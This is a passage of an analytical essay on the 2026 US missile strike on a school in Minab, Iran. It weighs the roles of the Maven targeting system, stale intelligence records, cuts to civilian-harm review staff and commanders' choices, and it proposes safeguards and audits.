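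Palantir's Maven Smart System was central to the campaign. It takes in more than 150 kinds of data, and according to the Post it suggested targets for the war, issued their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Its American version relies partly on Anthropic's Claude, which scans and summarises documents, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and had hit 5,500 by 11 March. Cooper said that AI tools had cut work that once took hours or days to seconds, but that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

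People involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that the Minab entry went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Nobody has reported that Maven or Claude mistook the school for a base from imagery. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on an American list, since planners had been preparing for a war with Iran for decades. There is no public evidence on whether or how Claude processed the Minab file.

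Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blame the people who gathered the intelligence and built the lists. They say software would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than an analyst and a simple internet search would have turned up the school. Albergotti wrote in March, when the investigation had barely started. By September, officials directly involved in the investigation had told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was to blame.

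These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People wrote the false entry and failed to correct it, and others then trusted software to do a check it had apparently not been set up to do. This looks like automation bias, though they seem to have been reassured by the lack of a warning from the software rather than by a recommendation.

Everyone quoted also has an interest in where the blame falls. Officers look better if the software failed, Palantir looks better if the data was wrong, and people who favour military AI would prefer that analysts were at fault. Records of what Maven displayed about the site, and to whom, would be better evidence than any of these accounts, but the Pentagon has not released them.

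### The civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon had staff whose job was to look for civilians before a strike. The Biden administration expanded the department's work on preventing civilian harm after the Kabul strike of 2021, and about 200 people eventually worked on it, including some 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to ProPublica's reporting as summarised by Straight Arrow News. Hegseth then cut most of the programme. Staffing across a number of teams fell by about 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten members to one. The command later refilled a handful of the posts.

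In May, the inspector general reported the same decline, citing lost staff, an idle steering committee and an unfunded data platform. Without the platform's shared records, nobody can easily tell whether mistakes are becoming more common.

No member of the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site, partly because so few were left and partly because planners had decided not to involve them, officials told Bloomberg. Such reviews were never compulsory but had become routine. A review would have included mapping the civilian surroundings and estimating who was present.

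Bloomberg says it is unclear whether this review would have exposed the mistake, but it had a good chance. A lawyer or weapons planner starts from a target file that claims the building is military, whereas someone mapping the schools in Minab would probably consult sources that the target database did not contain. The command had eliminated most of this review, which was the most independent check available.

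Some of this may be changing. Central Command held a symposium in October on reducing civilian harm, and Cooper had told Congress that the command was working to improve in this area. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final Minab report within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days would not begin as long as officials describe the report as unfinished.

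### Whether software could have caught it

The American military already had software that lines up two satellite images of the same place and marks the patches that differ by more than a set amount. Such software can easily detect a new wall across a courtyard. According to Albergotti, reviewers who noticed something odd in the last day or two before a strike would normally have sent the target for this kind of comparison, but nobody has established whether they did so for Minab.

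The result would have depended on which old image the software used. Comparing a 2026 image with one from 2013 would have shown the wall, the entrances and the playground as new, but comparing it with one from 2019 would not, because they were already there. The 2019 comparison might have marked only some walls built around a nearby clinic in 2022. To catch the error, the software would have had to use an image from when somebody last had good grounds for calling the building military.

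It would also have marked many other sites, because new walls also go up at military bases. If it had found changes at 400 of the first 1,000 targets and an analyst had needed 15 minutes to look into each one, the work would have taken 100 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 13 analysts. Searching public maps for schools and clinics at the target coordinates would have been even quicker and produced far fewer alarms.

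Software could probably have detected the school, as supporters of automation argue, but a person had already detected the change in 2019 and the targeting platform had already flagged that records were old. Another alert might also have failed to prevent the strike. A better design would resemble Arkin's ethical governor, which blocks fire unless there is a positive reason to proceed. Entries past their review date would drop off the strike list automatically, and an officer would have to sign by name to restore one.

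Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions have already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, though the number they missed would be more informative. The additions also show that engineers could build such a check when asked to.

### Whether a faster system would have repeated it

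An automated system using the same database, with no new check, would almost certainly have made the same mistake. If the database lists a building as a "Revolutionary Guard facility", a faster program will only rank it as one sooner. The failure was in certifying the target, which people had done at a desk over many years, in the calm conditions that Cummings and Heller both recommend. The missiles hit what their users had aimed them at and would have passed Cummings's test for weapons.

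Faster targeting also leads to more strikes based on outdated entries, even if nobody becomes more careless. If 1 in 500 entries describes a building that has since become a school, a clinic or somebody's home, a force that strikes 1,000 targets would hit two such buildings. At 13,000 targets, the number that the Pentagon claimed for the first weeks of the war, it would hit 26. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's Project Maven in its early days, told the Post that getting current and accurate data into the model had always been the biggest challenge.

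According to Bloomberg, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack at once, and staff used the time they saved to prepare a longer list. If they had used it to check the overdue records, they might have prevented the strike. The best argument for Maven in this case is therefore that fast systems can give people time to check.

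### Whether a more careful commander would have asked

Minab is a strong example for those who believe in moral investment. Commanders could have avoided the strike without knowing that the building was a school if they had taken seriously a warning that nobody had checked it for years, and thought about who might be inside by then. Nobody was attacking them at that moment, whereas the crew of the Vincennes believed they were under attack. The United States chose the day the war began. Because a building can't move, leaving it for the second day would have had little downside unless its occupants were likely to disperse, and commanders could have taken the school off the list in the meantime.

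A less flattering reading is that the commanders cared a good deal, but about a different outcome. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and an officer might sincerely have believed that every target left standing would lead to American deaths. The officers also knew what their superiors wanted, so on Lerner and Tetlock's evidence, feeling more accountable for the result could have made them hurry more.

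Extra time alone would not have been enough, because the building's database entry stayed wrong through several reviews over several years. A conscientious commander who sent the file back might have received it an hour later with the same classification, confirmed by someone who had checked the same database. Sending it back would have helped only if the commander had asked for something specific, such as the building's current use according to a source outside the target file. A commander can learn to ask for this, and an engineer can write it into a program, but nobody seems to have required it before the Minab strike.

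It also isn't clear whose conscience would have mattered. The Post could not establish who approved the school as a target, though such approval usually comes from a three-star commander or higher. On the first day of the war, an officer at that level was responsible for hundreds of entries. The 2019 analyst, who had looked at the site itself, probably had the best chance of preventing the strike. The system had no place for the analyst's note, and the analyst did what a careful person should do except push to get it in.

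### The records that nobody has checked

Investigators examined the Minab strike only after children had died, so it cannot be used to estimate how often people or software make such mistakes. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the other targets had overdue entries, how many of those entries were still accurate, or how many schools reviewers had already removed from the list. The commanders who bypassed the warnings may have been right about nearly every building.

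That would not necessarily excuse them. Suppose 400 of the entries were overdue and the school was the only one that was wrong. By Airwars' count, not checking would have caused an average of about 0.4 civilian deaths per overdue entry, which is a great deal of harm to accept to save 15 minutes of an analyst's time. If other entries were also wrong, the average would be higher.

A random audit would be unusually easy here, because the Pentagon has the list of targets, the dates of the warnings and satellite images from before the war. The auditors could learn how often the original reviewers were wrong, and could also run the new version of Maven on the old files to see which errors it catches.
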